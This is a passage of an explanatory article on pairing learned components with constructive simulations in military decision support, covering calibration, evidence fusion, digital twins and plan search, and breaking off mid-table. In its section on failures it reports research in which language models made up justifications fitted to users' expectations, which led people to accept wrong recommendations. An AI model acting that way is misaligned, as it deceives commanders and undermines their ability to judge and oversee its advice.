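# Combining deep learning with simulation in military decision support: limiting errors, explaining recommendations, validating the result

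## What the learned component and the simulation each contribute

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends, while a human decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists examples ranging from route planners and mapping tools to programs that estimate a weapon's likely effect on a target or indicate how an adversary may respond to a plan. Some of these systems combine a learned component with a simulation layer. The learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, might pick out vehicles in drone footage or draft a plan from a written order. The simulation layer is a model with explicit rules for movement, supply, detection and combat, and it plays out the draft plan before a commander sees it. Developers hope the simulation will catch the learned component's mistakes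 and supply reasons for the system's recommendations.

### From an order to a recommendation

In an invented example, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers receives an order to secure a river crossing within two days. The commander's staff first work out what the order demands by studying its purpose, the ground, the forces available and what is known about the enemy. They then draft several courses of action, which are plans that say which forces do what, where and when. One might send everybody over the existing bridge. Another might feint at that bridge and build a floating one upstream. Next the staff hold a war game, in which officers walk through each plan turn by turn while one of them plays the enemy. They note where each plan failed, compare those that are still workable and recommend one, which the commander may accept, change or reject. The US Army calls this sequence the military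 decision-making process, and many allied armies follow something similar.

Software can help at each of these steps, but simulation fits most naturally in the war game. A staff short of time may manage to game only two plans against a single enemy reaction, while a computer can run thousands of variations overnight. Developers find speed the easiest benefit to show. The ICRC report cites an experiment published in 2003 in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes, though that figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

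*Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making* (Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, 2018), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, places simulation within the "OODA loop", a well-known description of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The paper's version centres on a World Model, which represents the relevant forces, people and places, including uncertainties and assumptions. Sensor data and reports fill the model during observation. While orienting, analysts form hypotheses, for example about the opponent's intent, and sometimes discover that the model omits something important. They then decide by running the model forward under different scenarios to see which courses of action look desirable. Acting changes the real world, and the cycle starts again.

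The World Model may exist only in the commander's head, in which case the simulation is a mental exercise. Putting it into software takes, in the TNO paper's words, an "enormous effort of modelling", and the results vary widely in precision, from exact routes to broad indications of an opponent's likely strategy.

Kerbusch and colleagues find seven roles for AI in this cycle. Four match parts of the process: sensing, understanding the situation, generating plans, and learning, which here means correcting outdated knowledge, such as a wrong assumption about enemy doctrine. In the other three, the AI advises the person doing the work, challenges them as a kind of team member, or replaces them. Replacement falls outside decision support as defined here. The scheme comes from a case study of NATO's targeting cycle and has not been tested in a trial, which Kerbusch and colleagues acknowledge.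 They argue that AI should be used in the cycle only where it improves decisions or makes the process easier, and they call for a general way to measure that added value.

### Deep learning and constructive simulation

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes deep learning as fitting a function to examples. The input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The output *y* might be 1 if the image contains a certain object and 0 if it does not. An engineer chooses a flexible template with adjustable parameters and supplies many pairs of *x* and known *y*. An algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions differ as little as possible from the known answers. A deep neural network is a template made of several consecutive layers of simple units, which makes it flexible enough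 to approximate almost any mapping from *x* to *y*. For a classifier, the fitted function gives *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the input. Most deployed systems do not keep learning, because their developers fix the parameters before use.

A large language model applies the same method to text. It computes which word is likely to come next given the words so far, and by repeating this step it can produce a summary, an answer or a complete course of action. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of known answers. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely.

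Armed forces classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, such as a field exercise, real soldiers use real equipment. In a virtual simulation, real people sit in a simulated cockpit or tank. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment, though staff officers may give them orders. Constructive simulations are the type used to test plans. They begin with a set of positions, conditions and assumptions. At each time step, the program moves every unit according to its speed and the terrain, subtracts fuel, checks which units can see one another, calculates the results of any firing and updates the situation.

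Many of the rules involve chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observation post has a 0.3 probability of detecting a passing column in any one minute, and that the column is in view for five minutes. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The program draws a random number for each minute, so the column passes undetected in some runs and comes under fire in others. Analysts therefore make many runs and look at the spread of outcomes.

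The important difference between the simulation and the learned component is where their rules came from. People wrote the simulation's rules and can read, dispute and change them one at a time. Training produced the neural network's parameters, and a reader can't interpret a single parameter out of millions. The ICRC report draws a different line, between rule-based tools, which always return the same output for the same input, and learned ones, which may not. That distinction doesn't quite work here, because a combat simulation draws random numbers, while an image classifier with fixed parameters will usually give the same answer for the same image.

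### How learned components fail

The most troublesome failure is a confident answer to an unfamiliar input. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate it with a curve fitted through eleven points that lie close to *y* = *x*². The fit is good where the points are close together, but no data guide it in a wide gap between two of them. A very flexible network could swing widely there, yet it still returns a number. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily perform well on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. War makes such shifts likely, since the enemy has strong reasons to look and behave differently from the training data. Stadelmann and colleagues list several techniques for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but add that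 these often need specialist skill and heavy computation and that commercial systems often lack them.

Small error rates also accumulate. In an industrial inspection task that the same authors describe, a classifier is right on 95% of image patches, and an item can have up to 30 patches. For an item with 30, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The same calculation would apply to classifying 30 vehicles in a simulation's starting situation. It assumes that errors are independent. If one camouflage pattern causes the classifier to misidentify every vehicle that has it, mistakes will occur in fewer situations but affect many vehicles at once, which may be worse for a plan.

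In language models, the problem takes the form of false statements. Stadelmann and colleagues report asking a so-called reasoning model how a surgeon is related to a boy, after the text had stated outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because that is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web. Newer models may well pass this test, but they still produce text by its plausibility. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) points out that a false statement even in a summary may be catastrophic in wartime if senior commanders act on it.

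Both failures stem from dependence on training data, and data about war are poor. Probasco and colleagues note that recorded uprisings number in the hundreds at most, while weather forecasters have orders of magnitude more examples. Adversaries hide their rarest capabilities. Friendly units with bad radio links report their positions badly, and a single busy sensor can dominate the data on one area. Data also become outdated. In a hypothetical case from Stadelmann and colleagues, a system ranks a site as hostile because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, although it has since become a civilian logistics point. Developers sometimes fill the gaps with simulated data, but these help only as far as the simulation is accurate.

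A staff officer cannot read the reasons for a recommendation from a network's parameters, and asking a language model to explain its answer may be worse than having no explanation. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models made up justifications that suited the user's expectations, and other research in which such explanations led people to accept wrong recommendations more often. *AI for Military Decision Making*, which Probasco and co-authors published in 2025 through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeats the warnings about unfamiliar settings, scarce and skewed data, and language models that state falsehoods confidently or make up justifications.

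### Two separate claims for the simulation

People who want to add a simulation usually claim both that it limits errors and that it explains the recommendations, but either claim can be true without the other.

Another invented case shows how a simulation can catch an error. A language model proposes to send a tank battalion 300 kilometres on one load of fuel. The simulation subtracts fuel as the tanks move, they stop at kilometre 220, and the staff drop the plan. This works because the simulation computes fuel use, its fuel rule is right, and the staff act on the result. In a second invented case, an image classifier mistakes inflatable decoys for an artillery battery. The simulation starts with a real battery in that position, plays out a strike on it and records a success. This is a shared error, a mistake present in both parts, so neither reveals it in the other. Combining the two therefore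 limits errors only if the simulation is right in enough of the places where the learned component is wrong, and does not reject so many good plans that the staff end up worse off.

Probasco and colleagues would put much more trust in predictions based on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, than in predictions about human choices. Few combat models that predict human choices have ever been adequately validated. Some uncertainty will also remain however many times a simulation is run. They compare this to tossing a fair coin, where a thousand tosses establish the odds very well but don't help predict the next one. Predicting what an enemy commander will do on a given day is at least as hard.

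Adding a simulation may also make matters worse. The ICRC report warns that more complex planning tools contain more assumptions, that an early error can carry through every later function, and that merging many steps into one output may leave the human able only to approve or refuse it. Adding a simulation to a learned planner merges steps in this way. This seems a serious objection, though mostly to designs that hide the intermediate steps from the staff.

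A simulation can explain a recommendation only if three conditions hold. The system must have based the recommendation on the simulated outcomes, rather than ranking plans some other way and showing a simulation afterwards. Staff must be able to trace an outcome back to events and rules. The rules must also be realistic enough that the reasons a plan succeeds in the simulation would apply in the real world. Even then, the simulation explains only why a plan did well, not why the network proposed it. That is probably enough, because nobody judges a staff officer's plan by how she thought of it.

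However, a simulation can be hard to understand even when each of its rules is readable. An Army Research Laboratory review quoted in the ICRC report found that game-based simulations "gradually became hopelessly convoluted" as developers added more features of the environment. By contrast, the danger in the decoy example is that the simulation could give a clear, traceable account of why the strike succeeds, which would make a wrong plan more persuasive.

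### Four ways to combine them

When learned perception feeds a simulation, a network turns images and reports into the starting situation for the runs. When a simulation tests a learned planner, the network drafts courses of action and the simulation plays out each one before the system recommends any. A planner trained inside a simulation learns by trial and error which actions score well there. In slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2025), for example, a simulated combatant learns to move and shoot its way into a town that an enemy patrols. A surrogate model is a network trained to reproduce a simulation's outputs in a fraction of the time.

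Only a learned planner tested by a simulation is fully a simulation layer over learning, because an explicit model checks the learned output before it reaches the commander and can provide evidence against it. Learned perception feeding a simulation qualifies in part. The simulation uses the network's picture as its input, so it exposes a perception error only when the error leads to something absurd, such as a tank column in the middle of a lake. A planner trained inside a simulation does not qualify by itself, because the simulation is used only in training and the commander receives the network's output. A surrogate model does not qualify either, because it replaces the simulation's written rules with a learned component. Products can combine all four, so a buyer learns little from a brochure that mentions both AI and simulation.

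### From rule-based war games to language models

Testing a machine's plan in a simulation is older than deep learning. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, described an automated war game in which decision models built from rules of thumb replaced the human teams and a separate model worked out the operations of the forces. Human war games had been slow and expensive, and a single game could not show what would have happened with a different president or Soviet leader. Davis (1984), in *RAND's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, explained how a side chose its plan. Rules picked a tentative one, and the program then usually ran a "lookahead", a game within the game that used that side's assumptions about its opponent, third countries and combat. If the plan succeeded there, the side carried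 it out; if not, the program tried another. The planner used written rules where a current system would use a network, and because the lookahead relied on the side's own assumptions, it could miss a false one about the opponent. The software did alert the user when it had only the most general guidance for a situation, which networks do not do by default. Davis acknowledged that the game ran but still had far too few plans and rules, and he complained of programming techniques that were "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole". Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, described a persistent underlying difficulty, which was that the field had no acknowledged experts and no experimental data. According to Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents in the RAND Strategy Assessment System*, the programme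 did gain the ability to vary an opponent's strategy openly, whereas most combat simulations left it buried in their databases.

Learned planners attracted defence researchers from about 2018, after reinforcement-learning systems had mastered Go and were making headway in StarCraft. The ICRC report records speculation, prompted by those demonstrations, that some decision-support systems could outperform human planners. Unlike a war, a game is its own simulator, so a plan that wins in simulation also wins in the game. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, considered a different use for AI, which was to help players and simulated agents understand an adversary who is himself acting on uncertainty and false impressions. Language models changed the products from 2023 onwards. Palantir and Scale AI advertised general-purpose assistants, and Probasco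 and colleagues worried that some early demonstrations covered everything from identifying enemy units to generating courses of action, without making clear which uses had been tested. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that uses a language model to generate several courses of action. The French company Thales sells Anticipe, which combines machine learning with a wargaming tool. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, AI decision-support systems are now operational, and they count systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action among them. Such a ranking can come from simulation runs or from a language model alone, and the two may look the same on screen.

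## Turning sensor data into the simulation's starting situation

Before a simulation can start, every unit needs a position, a strength and a fuel state, and every bridge must be set as open or closed. Sensors and reports never supply all of this. The staff and their software therefore classify the sensor data, merge the results with reports and expert knowledge, fill in the remaining gaps, enter the result into the simulation and revise it as new data arrive.

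In an invented example, a relief convoy has to reach a besieged town. Route A is short but crosses a bridge that shellfire may have damaged. Route B is longer and avoids the river. A drone photographs the bridge, and an image classifier gives a probability of 0.80 that lorries can still cross it.

### Reading the image and adding other evidence

The 0.80 is useful only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 bridges with that score turn out to be passable. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) points out that a network's confidence scores often don't match its actual chance of being right, and corrects them with temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, choosing the constant that fits best on labelled images held back from training. With two possible labels,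 a constant of about 1.76 would turn an overconfident 0.92 into 0.80 (again invented figures). The method doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the network rates a wrecked bridge above a sound one, it will still do so.

Next the staff use Bayes' rule to combine the classifier's figure with other evidence. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a patrol reports that lorries crossed this morning, and that such a report is three times as likely if the bridge is passable as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. This multiplication is valid only if the two sources err independently. If the patrol leader was repeating what somebody had told him about the drone picture, the staff have counted the same evidence twice.

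Experts can contribute their knowledge as written rules. Burghouts (2023) describes a program that looks for door handles in a house full of objects that resemble handles. An expert defines the situation of interest in formal logic, and the program applies the definition to all of the classifier's predictions, including those with low confidence. Low-confidence predictions matter in war because faint detections of a vehicle and of fresh tracks beside it may together be good evidence of an ambush. Many systems instead use an uncertainty score to ignore predictions that are probably wrong. If an ignored detection was correct, the simulation can easily start with an empty field where there is actually a vehicle.

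### TNO's networks of expert-stated relations

Expert knowledge can also make up for scarce training data, so *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning* proposes combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicitly stated concepts and rules.

Researchers at TNO developed a system of this kind to help analysts understand an unfamiliar area, using smuggling in a busy city as their example. An expert names the concepts that matter, such as a vehicle's type, its hours of use and the places where suspects meet, and links each one to the concepts it is relevant to. Few people could say how much a large car's speed adds to the chance that its driver is smuggling, so the expert doesn't have to specify how strong each link is. A small neural network inside each concept learns this from examples.

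Each concept has a value, which is the probability that it is present or relevant. Sensors or people set the lowest values. The network then calculates each higher concept's value from its inputs, working upwards to a conclusion such as "smuggling". For the convoy, the inputs to "bridge passable" might be "span intact" from the drone image, "traffic seen today" from patrols and "river in flood" from weather reports. Values travel only upwards in this design, so if engineers confirmed that the bridge was passable, the network would not lower its estimate that the river was in flood, although a sensible officer would.

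The team tested the idea on the vehicle section of a large set of pictures that people had annotated with properties such as materials, parts and uses. One link the experts specified made a vehicle's ability to dive depend on whether it was globular, was ellipsoidal and had a propeller. After training on 80% of the data, the model scored perfectly on most concepts in the rest, but an ordinary network without the experts' restrictions scored higher overall. To explain this, the researchers pointed out that the experts had chosen their links from the names of the properties without looking at the data, and that the data had oddities, including submarines with no entry for being able to dive. They added that the ordinary network may have picked up patterns that gave right answers by accident.

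The expert links were more useful when information was scarce. An ordinary network given only the same basic inputs scored much lower than the concept network, and its scores dropped steeply as the training set shrank, while the concept network's stayed fairly steady. The concept network could also work out some of its concepts when inputs were missing, whereas an ordinary network needs every input.

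These tests leave out much that matters for a starting situation. The team used annotations instead of the images, so errors in image classification could not affect the results. The network also gave no indication of how uncertain its outputs were, an omission the researchers considered important.

Voogd and colleagues, also at TNO, combined a neural classifier of buildings with a network of relations stated by experts. The experts struggled to improve on the neural results, but the combination was easier to explain. In a network like the one for vehicles, an analyst who asks why a concept has a high value can see which inputs raised it and by how much. The analyst still cannot see how the classifier reached its result from the image, and the inputs' contributions do not establish causation. On this evidence, expert relations are worth adding to explain results and when data are scarce,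 but not yet to improve accuracy.

### Writing the situation into the simulation

Headquarters track their units and issue orders on command-and-control systems, which generally store information differently from simulations. If officers retype the situation into the simulation, they lose time and make mistakes. C2SIM, a standard from the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), gives both kinds of system a common language. TNO's *C2SIM Specification* summarises how it works. The standard is based on an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things that messages can mention and how they relate. A general core with a military extension covers all operations, and a second extension covers land operations. SISO issued the standard and the land extension in 2020. A script converts the ontology into a schema, a set of rules for the form of a message, which developers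 use to generate code and check messages. A server passes the messages between the systems.

C2SIM standardizes what the systems exchange but not how they transmit it. The long-term aim is for coalition partners to connect their networks, command systems and simulations "simply by turning them on and authenticating". This would remove many translation errors but not errors of perception, since a message that reported the inflatable decoys as a real battery would still satisfy the schema.

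The transfer to the simulation also has to preserve the probability. The bridge is either open or closed in any single run, so the software has to turn a 0.80 probability that it is open into many starting situations, for example 1,000 with the bridge open in about 800. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024) describes the same procedure for robots, in which the perception software represents its uncertainty as a set of samples and the decision-making software can process each sample separately. The software has to draw facts that depend on each other jointly. If one flood would close both the bridge and a nearby ford, drawing the two separately will produce too few runs with both closed.

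### Keeping the situation current with a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of one particular real system that is kept up to date with data from that system. For example, a simulation is a digital twin if it receives position, fuel and damage reports all day and adjusts to them, but not if it is only loaded once in the morning.

A twin mainly adds a regular comparison between predictions and reports. Suppose it predicts that a supply company will reach a crossroads at noon, but the company reports at noon that it is still four kilometres away. The software corrects the position, and the staff learn that they probably assumed too high a speed on that road. A twin can also keep many versions of the situation and reweight them after each report. In the convoy example, versions with a passable bridge start with 80% of the weight, and the patrol's report raises their share to 92%. But reweighting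 can't add a possibility that none of the versions contains. If all of them fit a report badly, the staff should suspect that the set is missing something.

A twin works best for friendly units, because they report their own positions. The software has to extrapolate the positions of enemy units between sightings, and these forecasts quickly become inaccurate. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) measured this for road traffic in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. Over three seconds, the best of five paths from a learned predictor was on average 0.63 metres from the true one, against 1.29 metres for a forecast that assumed constant speed and direction. Over eight seconds the figures were 5.00 and 5.17 metres, a difference well within the statistical error. An armoured column changes speed and direction more slowly than city traffic, but its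 commander can also decide to turn it round.

Shah and colleagues also warn about tests that put the car back in its recorded position at every step, because these hide how errors build up. Similarly, a twin will look accurate just after a correction, so a fair test compares the actual situation with a forecast the twin made several hours earlier.

### The convoy's choice

Suppose runs of the simulation give the following chances of success, which are invented. The last column averages the first two, weighted by the probability of each state of the bridge.

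| | Bridge passable (0.80) | Bridge not passable (0.20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Route B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the software treats the more likely label as fact, the bridge will be open in every run. Route A then scores 0.95, well ahead of B. If the software instead accounts for the uncertainty in the label, A's score falls to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78, and B is the better choice. More runs would not correct the first result, because the bridge would be open at the start of all of them.

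For a bridge probability *p*, route A succeeds with probability 0.10 + 0.85*p*. This exceeds 0.85 only when *p* is above about 0.88, a threshold that can also help explain the recommendation. The patrol's report raised *p* to 0.92, which would change the recommendation to A as long as the report was separate evidence.

Research on self-driving cars offers some experimental support for carrying uncertainty through from perception to planning. Shah and colleagues gave the same planner forecasts from two predictors of nearly identical design. Only one, called HAICU, could take in the probabilities that the perception software assigned to each object's class. In one example, the car with HAICU kept smoothly to its lane, while the other swerved hard to avoid collisions implied by badly calibrated predictions. They report that HAICU also coped better with complex driving scenarios, but this is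 weaker evidence because the data for those scenarios contained no class probabilities, so HAICU's main advantage wasn't available.

The convoy's staff can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to send engineers to check the bridge. If the engineers could establish its state before departure, the convoy would take A when the bridge was passable and B when it was not. Its chance of success would be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85, or 0.93, which is 0.08 better than B alone. If the probability that the bridge was passable were 0.50, the staff would be far less sure of its state, but the gain would be only 0.05 because the engineers would less often find it passable and change the plan from B to A.

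Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, automated this kind of calculation for cars that can consult a slow but capable vision-language model over a network. The software generates several plausible versions of the scene, which differ in what an object is or where it is. It plans a path through each by forward simulation and estimates how much the path's score would improve if the uncertainty disappeared. The score combines length, time, smoothness and risk of collision. The car queries the model only when the expected gain justifies the delay. In a driving simulator, this halved unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals, raised the rate of successful journeys by more than 6% and shortened journeys among moving obstacles by up to 26.2%.

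A cruder method is to look again whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) typically sets this level at 0.7 for a simulated robot, which can move its camera closer or push an obstacle aside. Each action removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty, so three in a row would leave a little over a third of it. Under the same rule, the bridge at 0.80 would not get another look, and the convoy would take the worse route. A suitable threshold depends on the alternatives, which a general setting can't take into account. The method of Chen and colleagues does take them into account, but it assigns value only to settling doubts that appear among its generated scenes, so if no scene contains an ambush, it assigns no value to looking for one.

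### What goes wrong, and how staff would notice

Simulation runs look normal even when the classifier's probabilities are uncalibrated. If it reports 0.92 when the right figure is 0.80, route A appears to succeed 88% of the time and beat route B, though its real chance of success is still 78%. The error can be found only by comparing past scores with what engineers found on the ground. If the scores are calibrated, about 40 of 50 bridges with scores near 0.80 should have been passable, though anything from 35 to 45 could easily be chance. Few campaigns will have 50 bridges that were inspected afterward, and the inspected ones will mostly be those the army wanted to use.

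A classifier that is well calibrated in peacetime may also become miscalibrated in war. Suppose that nine in ten bridges in the calibration images were passable, but only six in ten are in the war zone. By Bayes' rule, an image that used to indicate a 0.80 probability that a bridge was passable now indicates only 0.40, even if sound and broken bridges look exactly as they did. Neither the image nor the score would reveal the change. The staff would have to know roughly what share of the area's bridges were down, which an engineer officer can estimate but a classifier with fixed parameters can't.

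Stale data are easier to detect, provided that the software records the time of each observation. If there is a 10% chance each day that something closes the bridge, the probability that it is open falls from 0.92 after the patrol's report to 0.83 a day later, and route B is the better choice again. Software that ignores the report's age will keep recommending A. Staff would notice stale data on friendly units from a growing gap between the twin's predictions and the reports. There may be no reports on enemy units to compare, so the usual sign is a unit that hasn't moved on the map for a suspiciously long time. Lowering the probabilities as observations age is a simple precaution, although somebody has to choose the rate.

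Deception is much harder to notice, because a good decoy gets a high score. An enemy might lay matting across a broken span so that the bridge looks sound from above. Disagreement between kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together may reveal the deception. For example, the image may show a sound bridge while radar has recorded no traffic for two days and nobody is guarding it. Software that averages its sources hides this disagreement. Scores of 0.95 from the image and 0.15 from the traffic average to 0.55, which looks like ordinary doubt about a blurred photograph, so staff need to see the conflict itself. Even if all the sources agree, they may share an error because the enemy has faked the evidence for each.

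The last of these errors is to treat unseen forces as absent. Suppose the staff think there is a 30% chance of an ambush on route B. A drone with a 60% chance of spotting an ambush flies over and detects nothing. The chance of an ambush falls to 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%, but a simulation that contains only detected units will treat it as zero. If B's 0.85 chance of success came from runs without an ambush, and an ambush would cut it to 0.40, then B's real chance of success is about 0.78, which leaves it almost no lead over route A.

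Staff can check for this by laying a map of sensor coverage over the starting situation. If the enemy's positions stop where the coverage stops, the software has probably treated unobserved areas as empty. To correct this, staff can place possible enemy units in those areas, with positions that vary from run to run and probabilities that intelligence officers can defend. These will be rough guesses, but leaving the areas empty is also a guess, and usually a worse one. Once operations begin, the clearest sign of this problem is a convoy that keeps meeting enemies who appeared in none of the runs.

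## Letting a learned planner propose and a simulation test

Once the staff have loaded the starting situation, a learned planner can draft hundreds of plans in the time they would need to write one, but many of those plans will be bad. In a propose-and-test loop, the simulation runs each draft, the software discards or revises those that fail, and the staff see the plans that remain.

### From the commander's aim to a shortlist

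For the brigade that has to secure a river crossing within two days, the commander first sets the aim and the limits, which must be specific enough for a program to check. "Secure the crossing" might become two battalions on the far bank by the second evening, with no enemy artillery in range of the bridge. The limits rule out certain plans however well they score, such as any plan that involves shelling the town. If the commander forgets a limit, neither the planner nor the simulation will add it.

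The planner then generates candidate plans. Its developers have already decided what kinds of plan it can express, and the staff decide how many to request and whether to add their own. Software translates each candidate into orders the simulation accepts, typically specifying a unit, an action, a place and a time. Intelligence officers choose the enemy behaviours to test against and estimate how likely each is, and analysts set the number of simulation runs.

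After the simulation runs, a formula turns the outcomes into a score for each plan. The formula's weights set how many casualties are worth accepting to gain an hour. That is a decision for the commander, even if a programmer enters the numbers. The commander should approve the weights before anyone sees the results, because staff who adjust them afterwards can make almost any plan score highest.

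A plan that fails either drops out or goes back to the planner with a description of what went wrong. If the floating bridge reached the river three hours after the assault troops, the planner can send the engineers earlier. This feedback is probably the most useful part of the loop. But a planner that revises a plan ten times against the same 50 runs may fit it to the chance events in those runs, so the final version needs to be tested on new runs.

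Finally, the staff review the surviving plans and the commander decides. Listing the ten highest-scoring plans is a poor way to present the options, since they are often versions of one idea. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish Defence Research Agency system that positions the platoons of a mechanised battalion against an advancing enemy. The system sorts similar plans into clusters and shows the best plan from each. Schubert and colleagues argue that a commander who gets only a single best plan may end up ignoring the system.

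### Where the candidates come from

A language model can read an order as the higher headquarters wrote it and needs no training on the particular problem. Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, works from doctrine and a description of the mission. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* that this approach did as well as reinforcement learning in simulated wargames, and could do better once people gave feedback. A language model can also suggest something that no programmer foresaw, but the same freedom lets it include units and roads that don't exist, so its plans need testing more than those of other planners.

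Neuro-symbolic search restricts the planner to a vocabulary that people have written. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) describes "neural program policies", which the US firm Charles River Analytics developed. Experts define a small language of meaningful actions and observations, and a network learns by reinforcement learning which action to choose in each situation. Harradon gave a reporter the example of a driver, who chooses between left, right and straight on rather than considering every angle from 0 to 180 degrees. The restriction makes it feasible to search for plans for long operations, and people can read the resulting plan step by step.

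Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes a related method at the non-profit Parallax Advanced Research. Military experts draw flowcharts of what could happen next in each situation and mark which situations are good or bad. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one scenario with almost a thousand events. An algorithm then explores the paths repeatedly. In both methods, an option that the experts left out can't appear in any plan.

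The Swedish system searches for plans without a neural network. Schubert and colleagues divide the roads of Rådmansö, an area in central Sweden, into 14 "boxes" where fighting could occur, and a plan assigns each platoon to a box. The program starts with 256 plans spread evenly over the possibilities. It creates about 40% of new plans by taking a good plan and moving one platoon, usually to a nearby box. It creates the rest with a genetic algorithm, which normally mixes two good plans platoon by platoon and occasionally makes a random change. The program simulates each new plan, adds it to the group and removes the worst plan. The search stops when the best 40 plans have not changed for 17 rounds.

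For ten platoons, this takes about 4,500 simulated plans and under eight minutes on twelve processor cores. There are 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion, ways to place ten platoons in 14 boxes. Because eight are identical infantry platoons and two are identical tank platoons, only about 21 million of these plans are distinct. The program tests roughly one in 4,700 of them, so its search is systematic but can miss the best plan.

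*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) claims that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. The size of the Swedish problem casts doubt on this. With 16 distinct platoons, it has 2.2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements, even without considering timing, artillery or deception. A computer that tested a million placements per second would need almost 70,000 years to test them all.

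A sensible design could use a language model to outline plans early on, when the staff still want different ideas, and then use systematic search for narrow problems such as placing platoons. The search also makes a good baseline, because a learned planner fails less predictably and there is little reason to use one that can't beat the search on the same simulation.

### How much detail, and how many runs

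A more detailed simulation can reveal more kinds of failure, but it tests fewer plans in a given time. Park and colleagues propose matching the detail to the level of the headquarters. For the largest formations, they would place units on a grid and reduce each to an index of combat power. A division's simulation would represent battalions and companies, and a battalion's would represent individual vehicles. That is a reasonable start, but the mistakes the staff hope to catch are a better guide to what the simulation needs to include. A simulation that doesn't track fuel won't reveal that tanks can't march 300 kilometres on one load, even if it models each tank in detail.

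In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues at the British firm Frazer-Nash used two simulators from opposite ends of this trade-off. Command: Modern Operations is a detailed commercial simulator with many military customers, and RET is a simpler one that their company developed. Training ran at 85 time steps a second in Command and 735 in RET, partly because they ran 128 copies of RET in parallel but only three of Command. RET leaves out morale, fatigue, maintenance, fuel, food and water, so they intend it for use alongside a more detailed tool. They gave each simulator a different scenario, so their study doesn't establish whether a plan that wins in RET would also win in Command.

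The US defence research agency DARPA hopes to get both speed and detail by testing plans in two stages. In its *SCEPTER* programme, simplified models explore a huge number of plans, and only a few of the best go on to detailed simulators and human reviewers. DARPA gives speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time with up to 10,000 simulated agents, so a two-day operation takes between 2 and 17 seconds to simulate. But a good plan that scores poorly in the simplified models never gets a second test. Analysts could check for this by also sending a random sample of the rejected plans to the detailed simulators. If several do well, the first stage is rejecting good plans.

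When a simulation tests a large batch of plans with too few runs each, a lucky plan looks like a good one. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the simulation runs each one 20 times. The luckiest plan will most likely succeed in 17 runs, an apparent success rate of 85%. Analysts can correct for this by rerunning the leading plans with new random draws and reporting only the second set of results.

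Finding the better of two good plans takes far more runs. If one plan succeeds 85% of the time and the other 80%, analysts need about 900 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. They often need fewer if both plans face the same starting situations and the same random events, because the shared luck cancels out of the comparison. They can also save time by giving every plan a few runs, dropping the clear failures and using the remaining runs on the others.

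Running a simulation more times is useful only if something relevant varies between runs. In the Swedish simulation, losses come from US Army tables without random draws, and the enemy's routes never change. Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole process 100 times for ten platoons, which measured how consistently the search finds a good plan but not how often that plan would work against an enemy who acted differently.

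### The enemy's behaviour

Armed forces usually call their own side Blue and the enemy Red. Suppose the staff test three plans for the river crossing against three possible moves by Red's reserve, with these invented chances of success.

| | Reserve stays put | Reserve moves to the bridge | Reserve moves upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody over the existing bridge | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Feint at the bridge, cross upstream | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
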